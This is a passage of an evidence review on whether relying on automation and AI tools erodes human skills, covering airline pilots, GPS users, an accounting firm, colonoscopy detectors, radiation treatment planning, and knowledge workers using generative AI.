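Airline pilots lose some skills much faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, but their thinking skills, such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was, had deteriorated significantly. In the model, d is close to zero for scanning and handling skills and much higher for thinking skills.

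Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the flying. Casner and colleagues tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though only two of them ever practised with all the flying aids off.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. All 16 had learned to do this in training, but none still practised it. Fifteen could still tune the older radio equipment, but the pilots lost track of where they were or what came next, and only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach (an abandoned landing) without a significant error. In another test, the researchers secretly made one altimeter lag behind the true altitude. Every pilot noticed a problem, and the cockpit had another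 altimeter that worked, but 12 of the 16 followed the faulty one more than 300 feet from the correct altitude.

Nobody had tested these pilots on the same tasks earlier in their careers, so the study can't show how much they had lost. Navigation may simply be harder than holding a speed. But the contrast between the two kinds of skill matches the 1971 experiment, which had a baseline, so forgetting is the more likely explanation.

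Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). One interpretation is that pilots keep their skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing. If so, p should count the tasks a person thinks through as well as those they do by hand. But mind-wandering could also have caused the errors that day without any long-term loss of skill.

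Larger studies suggest hand-flying fades somewhat as well. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) gave 66 Boeing 737 pilots a simulator exercise with one engine out, no autopilot and a landing they had to abandon. Examiners rated 22% of them tolerable but notably weaker than the rest, although all had just passed their regular licence check. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their airspeed more steadily (a correlation of −0.44 with variation in speed, after adjusting for total flying hours). How much manual flying pilots had done over their whole career was not significantly related to how accurately they flew.

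That would mean past expertise protects a pilot less than recent practice, as the model predicts. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Ebbatson tested dozens of measures and used a more lenient significance test for recent practice than for career experience. The airspeed result would pass either test. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand and are good at it may also choose to do it more often.

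*Flying the Needles* (2016) partly avoids this last problem. It compared 126 randomly selected pilots from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots make far fewer landings because of their routes, regardless of how much they like flying by hand. They flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience did. The fleets may differ in other ways, but this study is the stronger evidence that practice itself matters.

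These findings are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who found hand-flying skills mostly intact. Casner's team counted only large errors, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, while Ebbatson used finer measures and a harder task. A rusty pilot can therefore do worse on Ebbatson's measures without making an error large enough for Casner's team to count.

According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), many pilots avoid hand-flying on ordinary flights, even when their airline allows it, because they fear triggering an alert in the airline's monitoring system. An engineer with a delivery target might similarly avoid working without her AI agent for fear of missing it.

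### Satellite navigation

Drivers who follow a satnav learn less about the route than people who find their own way. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested whether regular use also weakens the ability to learn routes without it. They asked 50 regular drivers, aged 19 to 35, to estimate their lifetime hours of GPS use, then had them find objects in virtual mazes without guidance. Drivers with more GPS experience did worse on spatial memory. Thirteen of the 50 drivers came back about three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply.

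Another possible explanation is that poor navigators are more likely to buy satnavs. Dahmani and Bohbot argue against this because heavier users had not felt that they had a poor sense of direction. But people can misjudge their sense of direction, and the follow-up had just 13 participants and relied on their estimates of how much they drove with GPS.

Later work makes a large general effect look doubtful. Miola, Muffato and colleagues pooled earlier studies in *GPS use and navigation ability* and found signs that GPS use may harm people's knowledge of their surroundings and their sense of direction. They found no significant link with wayfinding, the ability to get to a destination (r = 0.07, confidence interval −0.28 to 0.41). That interval includes both moderate harm and moderate benefit, and they rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias.

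### An accounting firm that lost a skill

The closest older parallel to a team that works with AI agents may be an accounting firm in Northern Europe. For *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 people, 13 of them at the firm, and some several times. From 2008, software handled the accounts for clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. It calculated how much value each asset lost every year, applied the tax rules and produced a finished report. It made almost no mistakes, so the accountants stopped checking the reports and rarely opened the function that explained its calculations.

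In 2015, managers replaced the old software with a general system that could not do this work. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began to ask about figures that did not match. Nobody had allocated certain depreciation differences, because the old software had always done it and some accountants did not know it was necessary. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old software's supplier.

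As a precaution, the firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. But one of the others recalled not listening during the training because the software already applied the rules. The expert left soon after the firm stopped using the software.

The case includes both kinds of loss. One accountant with 15 years at the firm had known the work well before the software arrived. Two others joined around when it was introduced and never learned the finer points. The accountants' skills were clearly improving again only by mid-2017, after they had completed compulsory training and spent a lot of time studying old records. Some of them were learning parts of the work for the first time, which may explain why progress seems slow for relearning.

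Rinta-Kahila and colleagues didn't measure anyone's skill and relied on people's memories of events years earlier. The new system also required more manual work, which may have caused some of the trouble. The errors are harder to explain away, because the accountants had missed a step they were responsible for.

### When losing a skill does no harm

Even so, the accounting manager considered the software highly beneficial (Rinta-Kahila, 2024). He may have been right, since it had saved his team time for seven years. Many people are slower at mental arithmetic than their grandparents were, but this does them little harm because they nearly always have a calculator. Keeping up a skill that nobody needs also takes time from learning something useful.

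A rough condition separates harmless losses from costly ones. Let G be the gain from each case that a person handles with the tool, L the extra loss from each case they must handle without it because their skill has faded, and q the share of cases they must handle without it. Assistance pays while

(1 − q)·G > q·L,

which is the same as q < G / (G + L). If an agent saves the engineer one hour per task, and her faded skill costs her nine extra hours whenever she has to work alone, she comes out ahead as long as that happens in fewer than one task in ten. For mental arithmetic, both q and L are tiny. For an airline pilot, L may include the lives of everyone on board, so even a very small q can be too much.

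The condition can mislead because L grows as skill fades. In the worked example, G is one hour and q is 0.1, so the agent saves the expert 0.9 hours per case on average. Suppose each unassisted case takes her an extra 20 hours multiplied by the skill she has lost. After a year she has lost 0.16, which adds about 0.3 hours per case on average, so the agent still looks well worth using. Someone reviewing the arrangement annually would approve it five times before the added time passes 0.9 hours, a little over five years in. From then on, she would have been better off keeping her skill.

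People can also underestimate q, which should include every case in which the tool is wrong and someone has to notice, as well as the cases in which it is unavailable. Yao similarly argues that losing routine skills looks harmless only if AI is always available and reliable. The accounting firm's q seemed to be zero for seven years. Then one management decision raised it to nearly one for that kind of work, and the accountants had few skilled colleagues to ask because they had all relied on the same software.

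The condition also leaves out who gains and who loses. An employer may receive most of G, while the engineer bears much of L when she applies for a job elsewhere and has to pass a test without the agent. For someone still learning, L should also include any later skills that depend on the missing one. Employers can estimate G from how long tasks take, but they have to test people without the agent to find L.

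## Whether experienced doctors get worse without AI

Researchers in Poland and Norway have tested doctors on colonoscopies done without the AI tool they had been using. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera into the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the tube out. The endoscopist is mainly looking for polyps, which are growths on the lining. One common type, the *adenoma*, can turn into cancer over several years, so the endoscopist removes any they find.

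*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites research on patients who had two colonoscopies in a row, which estimated that endoscopists miss 26% of adenomas. The usual measure of how well an endoscopist finds adenomas is the *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Among 136 specialists in one large study, the rate ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%, and each extra percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of cancer.

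Computer-aided detection software examines the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is one and what to do about it. Across 44 randomised trials that Spadaccini and colleagues describe, the detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it.

Colonoscopy is the best-measured case of possible deskilling because clinics can easily switch the AI off and already record what each doctor finds, using a measure linked to patients' later risk of cancer. Few employers have a comparable record of the faults an engineer finds on her own.

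But the software is a detector, not an AI agent. It only marks what the doctor has brought into view. The doctor still steers the tube, cleans the lining and cuts out tissue, and so keeps practising everything except, at most, part of the looking. If even this much help weakens a skill, there is more reason to worry about agents that take over whole tasks. A finding of no harm would be little reassurance about an engineer who lets an agent plan and write her code, because she gives up far more practice.

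### A fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The centres introduced a polyp detector in late 2021 for a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening. From then on, the detector switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the centres carried out some procedures with it and others without it.

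In their main comparison, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the detector arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

Before the detector arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4%). Afterwards they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

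The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved. It fell most at the two centres that started with the highest rates, including a drop of 12.1 percentage points at the one that started at 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues accept that part of this could be regression to the mean. A centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, whatever equipment it uses.

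If the link between detection rates and cancer also holds when one doctor's rate changes, a six-point fall would mean roughly a 20% higher risk of cancer for patients. However, the number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per procedure), so the doctors may have missed mainly smaller growths that carry less risk. But advanced adenomas are rare, and a study of this size could easily fail to detect a change in how often doctors find them.

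### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The four centres used the spare capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists, and diagnostic procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. People who had been waiting may have differed from earlier patients in ways that age and sex don't capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients in the main comparison.

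Zhou (2025), in the American College of Gastroenterology commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers such differences a major concern. She also notes that the study has no figures for withdrawal time, the time the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. Those figures could have shown whether the doctors had started to hurry.

The random assignment in the screening trial doesn't remove the problem. It could make patients examined with AI comparable to those examined without it after the detector was introduced. But the six-point fall compares autumn 2021 with early 2022, and nobody assigned patients at random to those periods.

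Doctors using the AI detector found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 procedures, down from 28.4% when they worked without it before its introduction. Their own skill could have dropped, with the detector only partly making up for the loss, or the patients examined in early 2022 could have had fewer adenomas. The study provides no way to tell these explanations apart.

If the doctors' skill did drop, randomised trials may have overstated how much these detectors help. The trials compare doctors using AI with doctors working without it, and when the same doctors do both, their unassisted results may be worse than if they had never used AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this may partly explain the gains in many trials. Zhou thinks this explanation is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

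### Forgetting or paying less attention

A fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a loss of about a fifth in three months. These doctors had decades of practice and were still doing nearly half of their procedures without AI. They had probably not forgotten what an adenoma looks like. The Boeing 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had kept their instrument scanning mostly intact after using automation for far longer.

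A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the detector become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when a detector was running. Doctors who have learned to wait for the detector's box might keep searching less widely when it is off. The experiment measured eye movements with the detector on, so it doesn't show that the habit carries over. Such a habit could form quickly and perhaps fade just as quickly.

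Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and put more effort into other parts. An endoscopist might watch each frame less closely but take more care to bring hidden folds of the bowel into view. This is reasonable, but the study didn't measure where the doctors' effort went. Better views of the lining should also have helped the doctors find adenomas, but they found fewer.

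In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study closer to a full removal test. Yuichi Mori, the second author, had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers expected AI to improve detection and the improvement to last after the AI was removed, so they were looking more for learning than for loss of skill.

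Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian outpatient clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to complete at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six were experienced, having performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study began. The other seven had performed between 100 and 1,000.

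Pedersen and colleagues counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of 5 millimetres or more. The Norwegian quality register uses this figure instead of the adenoma detection rate because it is available without waiting for a laboratory report on the tissue. Doctors estimate the size by comparing the polyp with an instrument next to it.

| Group | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Odds ratio, after removal against before |
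|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better. One doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, with more than 200 procedures in each phase. Another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, but with only 47 procedures in the last phase. These changes could be due to chance, or some doctors may lose skill while others gain it.

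The experienced group found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been unenthusiastic about the software, and a few endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. This weakens the test, because doctors who never relied on the detector would have little reason to get worse when it was removed.

With AI, the inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp rose by 43% (odds ratio 1.43, 1.11 to 1.84). They appeared to keep more than half of that gain after AI was removed, with a detection rate of 36.3%, but mostly because of a change in who did the procedures. Three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 procedures in the last phase. All three had relatively low detection rates in the first phase, 24.7% combined, so the group's average rose when they did so few of the procedures. The other four doctors' rate went from 37.5% to 38.8%. The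 odds ratio of 1.03 is a better measure because it accounts for which doctor did each procedure.

The study provides little evidence about this group because three of its members did so few late procedures. The group's last-phase procedures also took place an average of 17 months after its first-phase ones. New doctors might be expected to improve over that time, but there was no control group to measure by how much. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, however, so some of these doctors may have had little room left to improve.

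### How far the two studies disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that neither is a replication of the other.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as success | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by eye |
| AI use at the time of the later unassisted procedures | Still in use for other procedures | None |
| Time between the periods compared | About 3 months before and 3 months after | Last phase about 10 months after the first, on average, for experienced doctors |
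| Why a procedure had no AI | It took place before AI arrived, or on a day when the detector was off | It fell in the first or last phase, in the same order for every doctor |
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unassisted procedures by experienced doctors | 1,443 | 2,120 |
| Odds ratio for experienced doctors | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The difference in outcome may matter a good deal, because the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easy to overlook. If using AI makes doctors worse mainly at spotting tiny growths, the decline could show up in the Polish study but might not in the Norwegian one. That would also fit the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland. Doctors also judge size by eye, so a doctor who began calling more 4-millimetre polyps 5 millimetres would seem to have improved.

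Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked unaided, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any harm might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. This fits the idea that the Polish doctors' attention had changed. But the Norwegian doctors had AI for the whole middle phase, so nobody saw how well they worked without it then. The study therefore can't show that they got worse and then recovered, and averaging over the whole last phase could have hidden a brief dip right after the AI was removed.

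Both studies compare earlier procedures with later ones, so other changes over time could affect either result. In Norway, more of the patients in the last phase had symptoms. Pedersen and colleagues tested whether such differences mattered and adjusted for those that did, but they could adjust only for what the register records.

The two results don't directly contradict each other, because their confidence intervals overlap between odds ratios of 0.76 and 0.89. The low end of the Norwegian interval, 0.76, would take the experienced doctors from 28.3% to about 23%, a fall of around five points. The high end of the Polish interval, 0.89, would mean a fall of about two points. A true fall of between two and five points would therefore fit both results.

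The two studies may differ even though their intervals overlap. If both were measuring the same effect, a gap at least this wide between their odds ratios would arise by chance about 7% of the time. This weakly suggests a real difference, though the calculation is rough because the studies measured different outcomes. The Norwegian result is too imprecise to rule out a loss of skill that would matter to patients. The Polish result doesn't establish such a loss, because other changes that winter could have affected it.

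### Other tests in medicine

A study from Japan is closer to the Polish one in how doctors used the AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had installed the AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

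Adenoma detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI detectors were introduced kept a higher rate in procedures without AI, while those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. In Poland, by contrast, detection rates had fallen most at the centres where they had been highest.

This counts against the idea that alternating between assisted and unassisted work is enough to cause a loss of skill. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide some harm from the AI. The Japanese study also lacked a control group of doctors who never used AI.

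Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had trained with a detector had better quality measures in colonoscopies after their training ended. The study covered only six doctors, so ordinary differences between them could account for the result.

Outside colonoscopy, direct tests are very scarce. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 for studies of AI and diagnosis in any specialty, including studies of how doctors perform unaided after a period with AI. The review's only evidence that they get worse is the Polish study, which Sánchez rates as a signal and not a demonstrated effect. A single author chose the studies and didn't aim to include every relevant study, so the review can't show that no others exist.

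Many radiology studies compare the same readers with and without AI. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), for example, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues had eight trainee radiologists assess 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request, and with AI built into the display. Such comparisons measure what AI adds to a reading, but only testing radiologists after their AI is taken away could show whether months of use weaken their own skill. For ultrasound, the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* states that there is no direct evidence of deskilling.

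### What doctors fear

Many doctors worry about losing skills to AI, but researchers have tested far fewer for such a loss. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 88% of US doctors who answered the question were at least mildly concerned that AI would lead to a loss of skills. Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling. Wolters Kluwer sells information products to hospitals and surveyed only 355 clinicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* (2026).

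These figures are easy to mistake for evidence that doctors have lost skill. In June 2026, Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported the Wolters Kluwer percentages, suggested that the fear might be justified, and cited the Polish study in support. The article came out about two weeks after the Norwegian trial but didn't mention it. It quoted Mori, who had worked on both studies, as saying that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

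Doctors' answers to an American Medical Association survey suggest that their worry about losing skills mostly doesn't come from noticing a change in their own work, which limits its value as evidence. On a five-point scale, 70% chose one of the two highest levels of concern for medical students and trainees, 40% for their colleagues, and 28% for themselves. Trainees may well be at greater risk because they have yet to form the skills. The gap between colleagues and self is harder to justify. The doctors answering are, on the whole, one another's colleagues, so they either overestimate the danger to others or underestimate it for themselves.

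Only a quarter of 124 endoscopists in a study of polyp detectors at US veterans' hospitals worried about relying on the software too much, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. About three-quarters of the 124 used it in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies. They may be less worried because they know the tool and have seen how often it is wrong. Half said it gave too many false alarms. Heavy users could also be the last to notice a slow decline in their skills, since they seldom work without the detector.

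Most doctors use AI for work quite different from colonoscopy. In the American Medical Association's survey, 39% used it to summarise medical research and 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, while 17% used it to help with diagnosis. The colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors spot something on a screen, so they can't show whether a doctor who no longer reads the research or writes the notes is losing the ability to reason through a case.

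## How professional judgement shifts from doing to checking

Reasoning through a case involves more than spotting something on a screen. A dosimetrist, for example, designs radiation treatment for cancer patients. She has to aim enough radiation at the tumour to kill it while sparing the organs around it. She begins by working out what matters most for the patient, who may have had radiation near the spine before. She then drafts several plans with different beam angles and compares them. One may look wrong, perhaps because it gives the bladder more radiation than a tumour of that size should require. Finally, she picks a plan or starts again.

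A professional's judgement has four parts: framing the problem, generating alternatives, noticing that something is off, and deciding. If she starts with a finished plan from software, she can still do all four, but she has less reason to. The draft already reflects one framing of the problem, which she may adopt without considering another. She may not generate alternatives when she already has a decent plan. Her decision is often just whether to accept, edit or reject the draft. Noticing problems becomes a larger share of her job, but she has fewer plans of her own to compare the draft with.

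Polished drafts may make problems harder to notice. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) describes psychological research in which people were more confident in information that was easy to process, and more confident people put less effort into thinking further. A reviewer might read a junior colleague's clumsy draft more closely than a fluent one with the same mistake.

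### A year in radiation oncology

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a hospital system with five sites in North America during its first 12 months with RadPlan, the paper's name for an AI tool that drafts treatment plans for staff to review and adjust. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists (the doctors who direct treatment), 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists and 8 hospital administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 think-aloud sessions, in which staff talked through their work as they did it.

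The tool did well on the hospital's usual measures, making planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But some staff were doing less of their own work alongside the AI's draft. One dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan because it looked good enough. A physicist said the AI's suggestions had all started to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect. A senior oncologist, who described his intuition as "rusting", now less often sensed at once when something was off in a complex plan.

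Ehsan and colleagues call these early changes *asymptomatic effects*, because measures such as speed and plan quality don't reveal them. They propose that the changes then develop into *chronic harms*, which they began to see about six months in. By month nine, at least three of the seven participating dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at manual planning than a year earlier. In one workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan without AI. They managed, but took longer than they used to. A physicist also said he sometimes doubted himself even when he disagreed with the AI.

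The last of the three proposed stages is *identity commoditization*, in which professionals feel reduced to interchangeable supervisors of a machine. Participants worried about becoming "AI babysitters" or button-pushers, and some thought managers might come to see them as expensive supervisors for the AI, though managers did not do so during the study. These worries might lead some people to leave the profession. But a dosimetrist can dislike her new role and still be very good at planning, so this stage provides the least evidence about whether anyone's judgement got worse.

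A minority of the staff chose to keep practising. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. An oncologist spent one session a week outlining tumours and organs by hand, and recorded it as quality assurance. A physicist started a weekly bet in which the team predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. Guessing well required them to frame the case and picture a plan before they saw the draft, which takes far less time than making a full plan by hand.

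### Other explanations for the changes

The study had no comparison group, and some of what it describes could be sensible behaviour. If RadPlan's draft is better than 80% of the plans the dosimetrist would make by hand, one more handmade plan has a 20% chance of beating it. Without the draft, her second plan would have had a 50% chance of beating her first. She gains less from each extra plan when she has the draft, so she should probably make fewer. If she stops at one or two, she is practising less, but her judgement may not have become worse.

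The reports from month nine are more worrying, but they are mostly self-assessments. Ehsan and colleagues do not report how long the unassisted exercise took, or how long comparable plans took before the AI arrived. They also attribute a quote from the exercise to a physicist, although they say dosimetrists did the exercise, and they quote two physicists who are not in their list of participants. These may be labelling errors, but they make it harder to tell how many people reported a decline.

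By about month five, after staff had raised concerns, the researchers had also added a display to RadPlan that showed who had changed earlier plans, when and why. The dosimetrists who reported a decline in month nine had thus been working with both the AI and a possible remedy. If the remedy helped, the decline might have been worse without it. But the researchers had also been asking staff for months how sharp their intuition felt, which may have led some to notice a loss they would otherwise have missed, or to suspect one that had not happened.

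Participants used records from the new display to argue against a staff cut, and one oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 violations of dose limits that the AI had missed. With their jobs at risk, they had a reason to stress what the hospital would lose without them. But if the figure is right, someone on the team was still noticing errors. The figure would be more informative if the study also gave the number of violations the team missed.

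### When workers say they think critically

Interviews at one hospital system can't show whether people in other jobs also think less about AI-drafted work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in a wide range of occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks they had used it for and said whether they had thought critically about each one. They reported doing so in 555 of the 936 usable examples (59%).

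People were less likely to report thinking critically when they were confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds, which would lower a 59% chance to about 42%. They were more likely to report it when they were confident in their own abilities. Each extra point raised the odds by about 30% for confidence in doing the task without AI, and by about 36% for confidence in evaluating the AI's output. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, conclude from these results that confidence can go with more or less critical thinking, depending on what the person is confident about.

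Lee and colleagues also asked whether AI had changed how much effort six kinds of thinking took. For five of them, including recalling facts, breaking down a problem and putting ideas together, respondents reported less effort in 69% to 79% of answers and more effort in only about 4% or 5%. For evaluation, which includes checking quality, they reported less effort in 55% of answers and more in 16%. These results fit a shift towards checking, but they also suggest that most people don't put all the effort they save into checking, because even checking felt easier to more than half of them.

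Of the 319 participants, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI when explaining why they had not thought critically. Others said they lacked the knowledge to inspect its answer (58) or the time (44). One sales representative risked losing the job by missing a daily quota, which left little time to think about the AI's output. Among the reasons for thinking critically, 116 people mentioned avoiding a bad outcome, but only 13 mentioned developing their own skills. If that is typical, few people will check an AI's work just to stay in practice.

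As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, their survey doesn't establish that confidence in AI makes people think less. People are probably most confident in AI when a task is easy, and easy tasks need less thought. Some participants also confused putting less effort into the task with putting less into critical thinking. Each person answered only once, so the survey can't show whether anyone's thinking had changed since they started using AI.

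*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and reports that they became less confident in their ability to verify AI answers. The study treats this as a sign of eroding skill, which goes further than the evidence. People may have become worse at checking answers, or they may have learned how easy it is to miss a mistake. Lower confidence could still affect judgement even if skill stays the same. The physicist who doubted himself, for example, may have been right about a plan and approved the AI's version anyway.

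### Recruiters with better and worse AI

To find out whether a better AI makes people try less, researchers can randomly assign them to AIs of different quality. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, did this in 2022, before chatbots were common at work. The experiment tested a simple model. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and studying an application properly costs her C but always reveals the right answer. Let P be the chance that the candidate is good, given the AI's recommendation. She should study the application herself when

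C < P < 1 − C,

and follow the AI otherwise. If C is 0.1, she stops looking once the AI leaves her more than 90% sure either way. A more accurate AI will do that more often. She can therefore make more mistakes with a good AI than with a useless one, because the useless one would have left her to study every application.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to judge 44 applicants only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested the applicants in mathematics, so each one had a right answer. Each recruiter worked with a perfect AI, an AI that was right 85% of the time, one that was right 75% of the time, or no AI. They knew roughly how accurate their AI was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The first twelve applications were for practice.

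The table gives estimates for the other 32, adjusted for differences between recruiters. The score out of 10 also reflects recruiters' confidence, so a confident mistake lowers it more than a hesitant one.

| AI assigned | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 72.3% | 7.1 |
| Right 75% of the time | 30 | 75.4% | 7.4 |
| Right 85% of the time | 19 | 74.4% | 7.2 |
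| Perfect | 19 | 84.8% | 7.8 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, but about as long as recruiters with no AI. The weaker AI may have made people work harder, rather than the better one making them lazy. The two AI groups made about equally accurate decisions. The group with the weaker AI did better only on the score that included confidence, and that result was borderline (p of about 0.05).

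Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He also points out that recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done better by always following it, since they were right only about 74% of the time. This is a problem for Dell'Acqua's model, in which a recruiter who studies an application is always right. Effort improves a decision only if the person can tell when the AI is wrong.

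Experience did not solve this problem. More experienced recruiters seemed to benefit more from the weaker AI and less from the perfect one, probably because they went against the AI's advice more often. The experiment took about an hour, so it shows how people adjust their effort to a tool's quality but not whether their judgement declines over months of use.

### The case that judgement moves to a higher level

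Many researchers think that professionals who stop producing the first draft can use their judgement on larger questions. An engineer who no longer types every line of code may spend more time deciding what to build and how its parts should fit together. On this view, she has reorganised her work and lost mostly the routine parts of it.

Whether this happens probably depends on which tasks the AI takes over. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites the economists Autor and Thompson, who argue that automation raises the expertise a job requires when it removes the least expert tasks, and lowers it when it removes the most expert ones. A dosimetrist's job would demand more expertise on average if software filled in her forms, and less if it designed the radiation treatment plans and left her the forms.

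Software engineers provide the best evidence for reorganisation. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports a survey of 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. Most reported spending less time on most development tasks, with 82% spending less time writing code, and the balance shifted modestly towards checking. The paper describes a new kind of *supervisory engineering work*, which includes evaluating and correcting the AI's output but also directing the AI before it writes anything, so the engineer still frames the problem. However, these findings rest on the engineers' own impressions. They felt more productive but reported worse concentration and mental load.

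Records of what developers do suggest something similar. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of users of the coding tool Cursor. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz's post on Cursor's own website, reports that companies merged 39% more code changes after Cursor's agent became the default. More experienced developers were also more likely to plan before asking the agent to write code, by 1.6 percentage points for each standard deviation of experience, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* The difference is small, but it suggests that experience still helps people who no longer write most of the code.

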